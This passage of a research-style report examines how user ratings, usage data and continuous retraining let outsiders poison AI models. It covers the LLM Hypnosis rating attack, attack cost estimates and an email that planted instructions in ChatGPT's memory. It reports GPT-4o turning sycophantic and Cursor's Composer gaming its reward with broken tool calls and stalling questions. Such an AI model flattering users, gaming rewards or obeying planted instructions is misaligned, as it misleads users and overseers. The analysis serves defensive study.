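where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and d measures how far the model has drifted overall. A thumbs-up therefore pushes the probability of that reply up, and a thumbs-down pushes it down. DPO minimises −log σ(β(r_preferred − r_rejected)), which depends only on the gap between the two replies.

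Conversations can also be useful without a rating. Human reviewers at Google read some of them and suggest better responses, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives the example of a model that learns colloquial phrases and local references from chats.

### Which products train on their users

Most large consumer assistants now train on conversations unless the user opts out, and rating a reply can override the opt-out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells users who have opted out that if they rate a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. A version on OpenAI's main website, updated in March 2026, doesn't mention this exception. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user submits a rating, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five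 years and may train on it.

The practice has spread recently. Anthropic used to train on chats only if users opted in, but it switched to an opt-out system in 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide. GitHub announced a similar change for Copilot, its coding assistant, in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

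| Product | Does the company train on conversations? | What happens to ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex, for individuals | Yes, unless the user opts out or uses a temporary chat | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | Yes, if the user's setting allows it; incognito chats are exempt | Anthropic may train on the whole conversation |
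| Gemini apps | Yes, if the "Keep Activity" setting is on; temporary chats are exempt | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, since 24 April 2026, unless the user opts out | GitHub may train on ratings and on suggestions the user accepted or changed |
| Microsoft Copilot, for consumers | Yes, unless the user opts out | Microsoft's models can learn from ratings in aggregate |

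Developers mostly don't train on data from business products by default. OpenAI doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Enterprise or its API unless the customer agrees, and GitHub excludes data from Copilot Business and Enterprise. Anthropic makes an exception for ratings here too. In *Is my data used for training*, which covers its commercial products, it says it may train on material that customers send through the thumbs buttons. Some developers say much less. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, a zero on disclosing which usage data it trains on.

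These settings protect users' privacy, but they don't stop an attacker from influencing the model, because the attacker would leave training switched on. A business that buys an enterprise plan keeps its own data out of training but may still be using a model trained on the public's chats.

Some privacy measures make poisoning harder to trace. Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback before using it, and Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. If a company discards the link between accounts and their data before it counts each account's ratings, it can't later find and remove everything one dishonest user submitted.

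### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings have already helped to change a commercial model in a way its developer didn't want, even without an attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see there was a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

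The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked good alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This can happen in a weighted sum because an extra signal makes up part of the total score, so the others count for less even if their weights stay the same. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, which OpenAI thinks probably made the problem worse.

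Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' ratings, so a trial could have the same flaw as the training signal it was meant to check. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

This episode is the best public evidence that users' ratings can move a production model, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate poisoning. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with the same update without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change the ratings caused. The ratings also reflected a tendency shared by a great many users, whereas an attacker would have a limited number of accounts. Finally, the update changed the model's manner rather than teaching it a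 false fact.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change might also make an attack harder, since an attacker would have to imitate a satisfied user for weeks instead of clicking a button once.

### Teaching a model by asking and rating

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, first posted in July 2025, tested whether someone could plant false information with nothing but prompts and ratings. The researchers, most of them at MIT, assumed that the attacker can't write the model's replies. The model therefore has to produce the false statement before the attacker can approve it. A useful prompt meets three conditions:

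- It resembles the question to which the attacker wants other users to get a false answer.
- It makes the model give that false answer reasonably often.
- It doesn't make the model give it every time.

The researchers met the last two conditions by telling the model to choose at random between a true reply and a false one. The attacker then gives the false reply a thumbs-up and the true reply a thumbs-down. In separate tests, GPT-5 gave the false reply 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model, gave it 47%. Zephyr-7B, a weaker open model, included it in 68% of replies, sometimes with extra text around it.

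A short calculation shows why roughly even odds help. Suppose the model can give only two replies, and gives the false one with probability p. Training moves the log-odds, u = log(p/(1 − p)). A thumbs-up on the false reply raises log p, and

d(log p)/du = 1 − p.

If the model already gives the false reply almost every time, 1 − p is close to zero and the rating teaches it almost nothing. If the false reply is very rare, each thumbs-up pushes hard, but the attacker hardly ever gets to give one. The average push per attempt is the product of the two:

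p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is one half, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Thumbs-down ratings on the true reply add the same amount again. r starts at zero for every reply because training hasn't changed the model yet, so its starting value can't make one prompt better than another, although Hillel and colleagues also attribute the advantage to choosing prompts for which r starts near zero.

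In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public set of rated answers and represented feedback from honest users. They tried to teach the model about a made-up animal, make it spread false financial news, and make it write insecure code. The code contacted a website without verifying the site's security certificate, which would let someone else intercept the traffic.

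The researchers tested each model in two ways. In a multiple-choice test, the model picked between a true and a false statement, or between safe and unsafe code. In a free-answer test, it answered an ordinary question or request, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answer contained the poison. They checked a large sample of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with all of them.

| What the attacker tried to teach | Training | Multiple choice | Free answers |
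|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, with poison inserted directly | KTO | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal, through prompts and ratings | KTO | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Rarely |
| False financial news, through prompts and ratings | KTO | 80.7%, up from 34% | Rarely |
| Insecure code, through prompts and ratings | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, through prompts and ratings | DPO | 11% | 5% |

The higher figure for the invented animal comes from adding the target question to the end of the prompt, which ties the false reply more closely to what a later user would ask. In all these tests, the model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed, so a company checking only such scores would have missed the poisoning.

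### Choosing a falsehood and volunteering it

The multiple-choice results are less alarming than the percentages suggest, because a model that picked at random would choose the false statement half the time. At 51%, the attack had removed the model's preference for the truth but had not made it prefer the false statement about the animal. The 65% result and the 80.7% result for financial news do show a preference for the falsehood, though the unpoisoned model already chose the false headline 34% of the time.

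The researchers varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data in the news test. With 100 poisoned samples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time. This agrees with evidence from other kinds of training that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest ratings on other subjects don't counteract the poison, which is much the same explanation as for a rare trigger.

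When the model had to answer freely, the false facts almost disappeared. The researchers tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 samples, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned. Even with 2,000 poisoned samples, the largest of these amounts, the model still gave its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run where half of 10,000 samples were poisoned, the false claims appeared in 16% of free answers, but no ordinary user would supply half of a company's ratings. Hillel and colleagues expect that enough poisoned samples would eventually overcome the model's earlier training, and they may be right, but they haven't shown it.

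The gap makes sense because a multiple-choice question states the falsehood, and the model only has to rank it above one alternative. In a free answer, the falsehood has to outrank everything else the model might write. The training prompts may also have contributed to the gap. They included an instruction to choose at random, so the model may have learned to favour the false reply mainly when it received such an instruction. When the researchers inserted question-and-answer pairs directly, without that instruction, the falsehood appeared in 93% of free answers. A company therefore gets some protection, at least against new false facts, by letting users rate replies but not write the training examples.

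It gave much less protection against insecure code, which appeared in 60% of free answers with only 200 poisoned samples. The model had already been trained on both safe and unsafe ways of writing such a request, so the attack only had to change which one the model used. Hillel and colleagues draw the same conclusion, that strengthening an existing habit is easier than adding a new fact. The GPT-4o episode fits this pattern, since a chat model can already flatter. An assessor should therefore worry more about bad habits the model could plausibly have than about invented facts.

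Hillel and colleagues say that the effects under DPO were "comparable" to those under KTO, but their numbers don't support this. The false statement about the animal reached only 11% in the multiple-choice test. They don't make clear whether this is the final rate or the increase, but either would be far below 51%. They conclude that the weakness doesn't depend on the training method. A fairer reading is that both methods can pass on some poison, but the amount depends heavily on the method.

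### Poisoned preferences from people with more access

Earlier research on poisoned preference data usually assumed a more powerful attacker than an ordinary user. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr showed that human feedback could be used to plant backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests in general. Hillel and colleagues class this as an attack that assumes privileged access to part of the training process. A paid annotator at a data supplier might have such access, but an ordinary chatbot user normally wouldn't.

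*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes two more studies of this kind. In RankPoison, a dishonest annotator reversed some of the preference labels, which made the trained model write noticeably longer answers without much effect on other prompts. PoisonBench tested many models and found a log-linear effect, meaning that each doubling of the poisoned share changed behaviour by about the same amount. The first few poisoned samples therefore have the largest effect, and later ones add less.

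*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests that models are hard to poison through preference data, even for an attacker who can write the replies. The researchers used DPO to train models to express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion. They poisoned 10% of the preference pairs. The attack worked on 30% of test prompts with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. Both models had learned to prefer the attacker's reply in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but they seldom wrote such replies to new prompts.

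The DPO formula may explain this, as the paper also suggests. Suppose the preferred and rejected replies each start with a probability of one in a million. Training could double the first probability and cut the second to a tenth of its starting value. The gap between their r values would grow by log 20, or about 3, which is clear progress under the formula. But the model would still write the preferred reply only twice in a million attempts. This could also explain why Hillel and colleagues got such weak results with DPO.

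*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) makes a related point about attacks that reverse labels in a fixed dataset. Preferences are choices between replies, not numerical scores, so their effect on the trained model is less direct and harder to predict than in other kinds of reinforcement learning.

*AI Integrity* describes a slower attack, in which users repeatedly draw out biased replies and reward them until the model shifts. It points out that this needs no access to the company's internal systems, but mentions the attack only in passing and doesn't test it.

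### From the experiment to a commercial product

Hillel and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters on their own equipment rather than attacking a live product. They assembled the poisoned records with a script, following what an attacker could obtain. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. Nobody has publicly shown a user planting a chosen falsehood or coding flaw in a commercial model by rating its replies.

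The training process may also differ. KTO trains the model on the reply that the attacker approved, whereas in the process OpenAI describes, the model writes new replies during training and the reward signals score those. If a reward model learned from the attacker's ratings to score the false statement about the animal highly, this would matter only when the model being trained wrote something similar. Even then, the score would be only one term in the weighted sum, and the signals for correctness and safety could counteract it. Insecure code might get through more easily, because the model would sometimes write it even without poisoning, and a test that checks only whether the program runs would pass it.

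Losses on the way into the dataset matter as well. If the model gives the wanted reply with probability p and the company trains on a fraction q of its ratings, an attacker who needs 100 approved replies must make about

100 / (p · q)

attempts. With GPT-5's rate of 43% and a company that used every rating, that is about 230 attempts, which one person could make in a few days. If the company used one rating in a hundred, it would be about 23,000, and the attacker would need many accounts or a program to do the work. The figure of 100 comes from the multiple-choice news test, so it is a low estimate for anything that has to appear in free answers. These attempts would also look strange in the records, since few honest users ask a chatbot again and again to choose between the same two sentences.

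As with the letters about the local builder, honest ratings can outweigh a falsehood on a popular subject, but few people will ever ask about an invented animal. Insecure code is a worse problem for the company because many users can't tell that it's unsafe and may approve it themselves if it runs. Coding assistants can learn from this approval even without a rating, since GitHub's list of possible training data includes the suggestions that users accept.

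An attacker also has to wait for the next version to see whether any of this worked. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, or about one every ten weeks. The axle manufacturer's crack detector is frozen, so an outsider has no such opportunity. If the manufacturer later let customers report cracks that the system had missed, and retrained on those reports, customers could add to the training data for the first time. Its inspectors could still ask for each axle back and examine it before adding the photograph, but no company can check millions of thumbs-up clicks that way.

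## Models retrained continuously on data from deployment

If a company trains a model once and then freezes it, outsiders have one chance to poison it. If the company retrains the model every few months, an attacker who failed can try again with the next version. With online learning, in which the company keeps updating a released model as new data arrives, the next chance may come within hours.

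Makers of spam filters and antivirus software have long had to retrain their models, because spammers and malware authors keep changing what they send. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Berend and colleagues, 2020) points out that a malware detector needs a continuous supply of harmless and malicious files from many sources, which gives attackers a target.

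### Spam filters and malware detectors

Gmail's spam filter learns from users' reports, including reports that a message was not spam. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to exploit this by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. His account is good evidence that outsiders can send false reports to a closed system on a large scale, but he doesn't say whether any of the attempts let more spam through.

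Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so skewing one classifier may not be enough. Bursztein also advises companies to limit how many examples each user can contribute, or to give less weight to users who report a lot. If an attacker needs m reports and the limit is c per account, they need m/c accounts. But Bursztein adds that limits on what one account can do are a major reason black markets in accounts exist.

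A spammer can also influence a filter without reporting anything, because the emails themselves are training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes, an open-source filter, and found that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make it useless. A more focused version of the attack stopped victims from receiving particular emails. One method is to fill spam with words that appear in ordinary mail. The recipient correctly reports the message as spam, and the filter learns to distrust those words. An attacker might need only a few dozen messages to reach 1% of the training data for one person's filter, but would need an enormous number for Gmail's.

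Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, describes the same imbalance in one of the company's own products. The model is part of a larger anti-spam system, so outsiders can't query it directly, but it still learns from email they send. Kaspersky's researchers therefore consider poisoning far more dangerous to the model than attempts to fool it after training.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates the VirusTotal case to 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Somebody had uploaded many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time. The researchers concluded that somebody had used a program called metame to generate variants of a single file. Some variants wouldn't run, but scanners still classified them as the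 ransomware.

An earlier version of the entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, says that most of the files wouldn't run and that they poisoned the data from which antivirus models learn. Neither version reports a test of any antivirus model before and after the upload. Nobody identified the uploader, so the purpose is a guess. Malware authors also use such programs to evade detection, and the uploader may only have wanted to see which variants the scanners missed. The case shows that an anonymous person can easily put files where antivirus companies collect them, but it provides little evidence about the damage.

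Companies often assign the labels themselves, which usually limits what an outsider can do. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues got around this by putting small malicious patterns into harmless Android apps so that antivirus scanners would label the apps as malware. A detector trained on the scanners' labels then learns from false ones. An earlier attack by Suciu and colleagues needed the scanners to keep labeling altered apps as harmless. Together, the two studies suggest that an outsider can influence VirusTotal's labels in either direction.

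### How much Tay learned

Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, Tay, is a more doubtful case. On 23 March 2016, it began posting racist and sexist messages, including one denying the Holocaust. Microsoft's first statement, quoted by Ingram (2016), blamed learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The company later blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it didn't describe, and deleted as many as 96,000 tweets, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016).

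According to a timeline by the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), the turning point came at about 16:50, when a user discovered that Tay would repeat any text after the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on the message board 4chan. If Tay only repeated what users typed, this was not data poisoning, because the model would have behaved normally for everyone else once those users stopped. *Repeat After Me*, by flyingpenguin, argues that the abuse had nothing to do with learning.

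Exploring Possibility Space says instead that the repeated phrases entered Tay's language system and became available for later conversations. In an example from the AI Incident Database, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay brought up Hitler in its reply without prompting. But one reply can't show where the words came from. Tay might have stored them from another user, or Microsoft might have included similar text before release. Since Microsoft never explained the flaw, the evidence doesn't settle how much Tay learned from its attackers and how much it merely repeated.

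### Material from people who aren't customers

Other products also record material that their customers didn't write. How much an outsider can do with it depends on who supplies the label or the reward:

| Material | Who can shape it without being a customer | Who supplies the label or reward |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows an address | The recipient, by reporting a message or leaving it alone |
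| Scanned files | Anyone who can upload a file or get it onto a customer's computer | Antivirus scanners and analysts |
| Code in a customer's project | The authors of any outside code it uses | The programmer, by accepting or rejecting a suggestion |
| Road scenes filmed by customers' cars | Anyone who can put something beside the road | The company's labellers, or the driver's reactions |

An attacker could stick yellow squares on stop signs, hoping that cars will film them for a driver-assistance company. But the company's labellers would still label the signs correctly, which would teach the model to ignore the squares. The 2017 stop-sign backdoor worked because the researchers could also supply false labels.

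However, correct labels don't always protect a model. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) study attacks on intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic for signs of a break-in. The poisoned samples in these attacks carry correct labels. An outsider may be able to send traffic to the network without access to the detector.

Someone who publishes a software library controls some of the code that a coding assistant reads, but not what the assistant suggests or how the programmer reacts. To poison the assistant's retraining data, the library would have to lead the assistant to suggest flawed code that programmers accept. This is plausible if the code is insecure but runs correctly, and much less plausible if it fails.

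### What each new training run offers an attacker

The practical difference between one-off, periodic and continuous training is how soon an attacker can see the result and act on it:

| Training | Chances to poison | When the attacker sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Once, as with the axle manufacturer's crack detector | One, before the company freezes the dataset | After release, if the attacker can use the product at all |
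| Periodic, as with most chat models | One for each new version, every few weeks or months | After each release |
| Continuous, as with Cursor's Tab model | About 12 to 16 a day | Within hours |

The last row comes from Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, who says that Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of T attempts succeeds is

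1 − (1 − s)^T.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (s = 1%), an attacker who gets one attempt a year has a 1% chance of succeeding each year. An attacker who gets 12 a day has an 11% chance of succeeding at least once on the first day and a 97% chance within 30 days. These figures treat attempts as independent, which they aren't in practice, because a filter that stops the first will probably stop later copies too. But an attacker who can see each failure can also change the method, and a fixed s doesn't account for that.

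Continuous updating can also hinder the attacker, because later data can undo the poison. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, distinguish an "offline" attack, in which the attacker alters data once before training begins, from an "online" attack, in which the attacker keeps altering data and adapts as training proceeds. They say the effect of an offline attack may quickly fade, whereas that of an online attack can persist throughout training.

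A simple model shows the difference. Let b_t be the strength of the unwanted behaviour after t updates. Suppose that honest data removes a fraction λ of it at each update, and that the attacker adds δ each time:

b_(t+1) = (1 − λ) · b_t + δ

If the attacker stops, δ is zero and each update multiplies the behaviour's strength by 1 − λ. With λ at 5%, the behaviour halves after about 14 updates, or roughly a day at Tab's pace. If the attacker continues, it levels off at δ/λ, which at the same λ is 20 times the effect of one update. Nobody has published λ for a commercial model. It is probably small for a rare trigger, because honest users never supply examples that counter the behaviour.

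How long a poisoned sample stays in the training data depends on the type of retraining. Cursor trains each Tab checkpoint on reactions to the checkpoint just before it, so old poisoned samples drop out. A company that archives everything and retrains on the whole archive will train every later version on the poisoned sample unless it finds and removes it. Such a company updates its model less often, but an attacker needs to succeed only once.

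Frequent releases also help the defender, provided somebody notices the change in the model. A company with a new checkpoint every few hours can replace a bad one quickly, and an attacker who keeps trying leaves more records to find.

### Cursor's reward path

Cursor's Tab model runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If it is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain gives a simplified version of how Cursor turns these reactions into rewards:

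- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion.
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it.
- 0 if the model shows nothing.

If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Training therefore favours suggestions that people accept more than a quarter of the time. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether the model can then suggest edits elsewhere.

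The training step estimates the direction that would raise the average reward:

∇J = E[R · ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the code the programmer has open, a is the suggestion, π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion, and R is the reward. Pressing Tab determines only R, as rating a chatbot's reply does, but the user can also influence s by choosing what code to open.

Cursor applied a similar approach to Composer, as Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026. Users typically react within an hour of an edit. Comparing versions of Composer 1.5, the company reported that edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often after this training and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These self-reported figures indicate that users' reactions change a commercial model. It is less clear how far the newer Composer 2.5 depends on these reactions. *Cursor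 Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says that Composer 2.5's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated environments and that Cursor hasn't disclosed all its training data.

Jackson and colleagues also report two occasions, neither of them an attack, when the rewards taught Composer the wrong thing. In one case, Cursor was discarding any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files or running commands. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, a proper attempt would receive a negative reward on average, while a broken call would receive no reward, so training favoured broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

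In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Asking the user a question postponed the edit and avoided any penalty for bad code, so Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits. Nothing in the reward discouraged this, so the share of replies with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

In both cases, the rules about which records to count are part of the reward. A flaw in such a rule affects every interaction it applies to, so adding honest users doesn't dilute it. An outsider can't rewrite Cursor's rules but can look for easy ways to earn a reward under them. For example, if a system rewarded accepted suggestions even when the user deleted them ten seconds later, an attacker could approve bad code without keeping any of it. Cursor measures whether edits stay in the code, which would catch this trick if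 the measure also affects the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such failures easier to find than simulated tasks do, because people trying to get work done won't put up with them. This is persuasive for faults that ordinary users encounter, but user complaints give less protection against deliberate poisoning. The attacker's accounts aren't trying to get work done, and honest users won't complain about a behaviour they never trigger. The drop in editing was also visible in an overall average, which a backdoor would barely change.

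### 250 false reactions to Tab

At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles about 25 million in a cycle of 1.5 hours and 33 million in a cycle of 2 hours. Suppose an attacker contributes 250 false sessions to one cycle, each with a single request. Their share is

250 / 25,000,000 = 0.001%,

or 0.00075% for the longer cycle. Several details could raise it:

- A session may contain many requests. With 100 in each, the attacker would contribute 25,000 requests, or 0.1%.
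- Tab shows nothing in response to many requests, so reactions are fewer than requests. If only one request in ten led to a suggestion, 250 reactions would be 0.01% of the total.
- Some users' activity may never enter training, which would also make the attacker's share larger.

Cursor hasn't published how many reactions it uses in each step.

Averaging weakens the effect of a small share of false reactions. If m of the N reactions in an update push in the attacker's direction, averaging scales that push by m/N. At a share of 0.001%, the push is a hundred-thousandth of what it would be if every reaction came from the attacker. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's training needs large batches just to find a signal in the noise of honest reactions. A handful of false ones would normally be lost in the same noise.

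This protects some contexts much better than others. Suppose that honest users react k times to a certain kind of suggestion in one cycle and accept it with probability p, which is below 25%. An attacker then adds m acceptances. Under Jain's simplified reward, showing the suggestion becomes worthwhile when

(p·k + m) / (k + m) > 0.25, which means m > k · (0.25 − p) / 0.75.

If honest users accept a bad suggestion 5% of the time, the attacker needs false acceptances equal to more than about 27% of the number of honest reactions. That is about 267,000 for a common situation with a million honest reactions and about 80 for an obscure library with 300. With 250 false acceptances, the attacker could outvote honest users only in situations with fewer than about 940 honest reactions.

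Outvoting honest users in that context changes the direction of training there, but the attacker's push is still only m/N of the whole update, so the attacker would probably have to keep it up over many cycles. The model also uses the same weights for similar code, so honest reactions to better-known libraries may counteract the attack. And if the model has already learned to suppress the suggestion, the attacker can't accept it because it no longer appears.

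Because of these difficulties, the finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor may not hold for reactions. Souly and colleagues trained models directly on whole documents of the attacker's text, whereas 250 reactions are only 250 yes-or-no answers. Hillel and colleagues showed that ratings can change a model, but they trained it on a small fixed dataset. No published experiment has tested whether the number needed stays constant when a company averages millions of reactions and replaces them every few hours.

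The number of honest reactions in a context could also fall. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. A version for one kind of work would learn from fewer people, so a single attacker would have more influence. A version for one organisation would exclude most outsiders, but staff and people who write third-party code the organisation uses could still influence the model.

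### The evidence from federated learning

The best evidence that products in use are hard to poison comes from federated learning, in which a company trains a shared model on data that stays on its users' devices. Google has used it to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, and Apple to recognise speech for Siri. In each round, the server sends the current model θ to n devices. Each device trains it on local data and returns the change in the weights, Δ_k. The server then averages the changes:

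θ_new = θ + η · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_n) / n

Here η controls the size of the step. The server can't inspect the data, so it might seem especially exposed.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that earlier researchers exaggerated the danger by assuming an implausibly powerful attacker. Some published attacks needed control of a quarter of all devices, which would be 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered it realistic for an attacker to poison the data on up to 0.1% of devices, or to break into up to 0.01% and send back any change to the model they like. Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations is 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 each.

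They then tested attacks meant to make a model worse for everybody, using three public datasets. Against plain averaging with no defence, poisoning the data on 0.1% of devices reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 2 percentage points, and compromising 0.01% of devices reduced it by 3.7 to 10 points. Those figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives different ones for a dataset of handwritten characters, about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for compromised devices, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

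Simple defences brought the loss down to 1 point or less. One limits the length of each device's change. If Δ_k is longer than a threshold τ, the server shrinks it to length τ, so no single device can dominate the average. Another limits how much data each device can contribute, which is similar to Bursztein's advice for spam reports. The researchers also ran a stronger attack for 5,000 rounds, in which the attacker fully controlled 0.1% of devices. The model lost less than 5 points with the length limit and nothing with either of two more elaborate defences.

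Shejwalkar and colleagues explain the resistance of plain averaging mainly by the way the server chooses devices. In their tests, it picked 25 to 50 per round, so most rounds included no attacker. If 0.1% of devices are poisoned, a round of 50 includes at least one with probability

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%.

But they also note that real systems may pick up to 5,000 devices per round, and then the probability that the attacker is present in a given round is over 99%. At that size, the protection has to come from averaging and the limits on each device.

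The study is strong evidence against the idea that a few dishonest users can ruin a product for everyone. Two of its four researchers worked for Google, which has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the other evidence that general damage needs a large share of the data. The study provides less evidence about backdoors, which the researchers did not test. *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* argued in 2020 that an attacker can succeed by choosing inputs that few honest users have. Averaging also protects Tab least on those inputs. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) reports that backdoor attacks are more effective when the attacker anticipates other users' contributions.

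Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the company keeps fake accounts under control. They say that if an attacker can operate millions of them, the company should fix that before using federated learning. This assumption may not hold for other products. Individual subscriptions to Cursor start at $20 a month, so a hundred accounts would cost $2,000 a month, far less than a network of hacked phones would cost.

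Finally, they dismiss repeated, adaptive data poisoning as impractical because the attacker can't see the model being trained. In the systems they describe, the model on a user's phone is different from the one being trained, so querying it reveals nothing useful. This reason doesn't apply to Cursor, where users work with the latest checkpoint and their reactions are used to train the next one. An attacker could see the effect of one attempt before making another. Cursor is better protected in other ways, because it can inspect its records and its users can't send it weight updates.

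### Agents that learn from use

Agents read emails, web pages and files as they work, so outsiders can influence more of the data that the agents may later be retrained on. There seems to be no published test, from 2026 or earlier, in which outsiders poisoned a commercial agent by planting content in the usage data its developer retrained it on.

An attempt to reproduce Cursor's method gives some idea of how quickly such a model can change. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the developers of RLinf, a training program, modified an open-source coding tool to record each reaction. Pressing Tab counted as acceptance, and doing nothing for ten seconds or editing something else counted as rejection. They used these reactions to update the model directly, without a separate reward model.

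The developers did not have enough real users, so they used another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score the suggestions from 0 to 10. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 examples, and its average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Some of the gain may be specific to DeepSeek-V3.1's scoring, since it supplied the scores for both training and testing. A few thousand consistent scores were enough to change a small model considerably, but they all came from one source, whereas an attacker's feedback would be mixed with feedback from honest users.

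RLinf's method also limits how far the model can move in a single update, which makes a sudden change harder but doesn't stop a gradual one. If each update could raise the probability of a suggestion by at most 20%, twelve updates could still raise it almost ninefold (1.2^12 ≈ 8.9). A company that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one could miss this drift, so it also needs to compare each checkpoint with an older version it trusts.

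Outsiders can also change an agent's behaviour without any retraining. MITRE ATLAS describes an exercise in which researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. When ChatGPT processed the email, the instructions made it save memories, which are notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The memories contained instructions to retain sensitive information and follow the researchers' commands in later conversations. The attack persisted and came from someone other than the customer, but it changed stored notes rather than the model's weights. It affected only that user's account, and the notes could be deleted.

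Altered memories could lead to data poisoning if the developer later trained on conversations those memories had influenced. The attacker's instructions might then affect other users, even after the first victim had deleted the altered memories. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

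## Filtering the data and testing the trained model

A poisoned sample that reaches a company may still do no harm. A filter may discard it, later training may weaken what the model learned from it, or a tester may notice the result before release. He and colleagues base much of their argument on filtering and later training.

### Records of origin

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes a thorough version of this check. The company keeps a signed ledger of every change to its training data, and staff can add entries but not alter old ones. Anyone who revises a file signs the new version. Before each training run, the company verifies the database's certificate. If verification fails, it stops the run and audits the whole database.

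This should expose anyone who changes the records after the company has accepted them, such as a thief with a stolen storage key. Like a hash taken on delivery, it doesn't detect poison that was in a sample when it arrived. Even an accurate log of the sender and date of all forty letters about the local builder wouldn't show the newspaper that the letters were false. But once somebody discovered the lie, the log would help the newspaper find every letter that repeated it.

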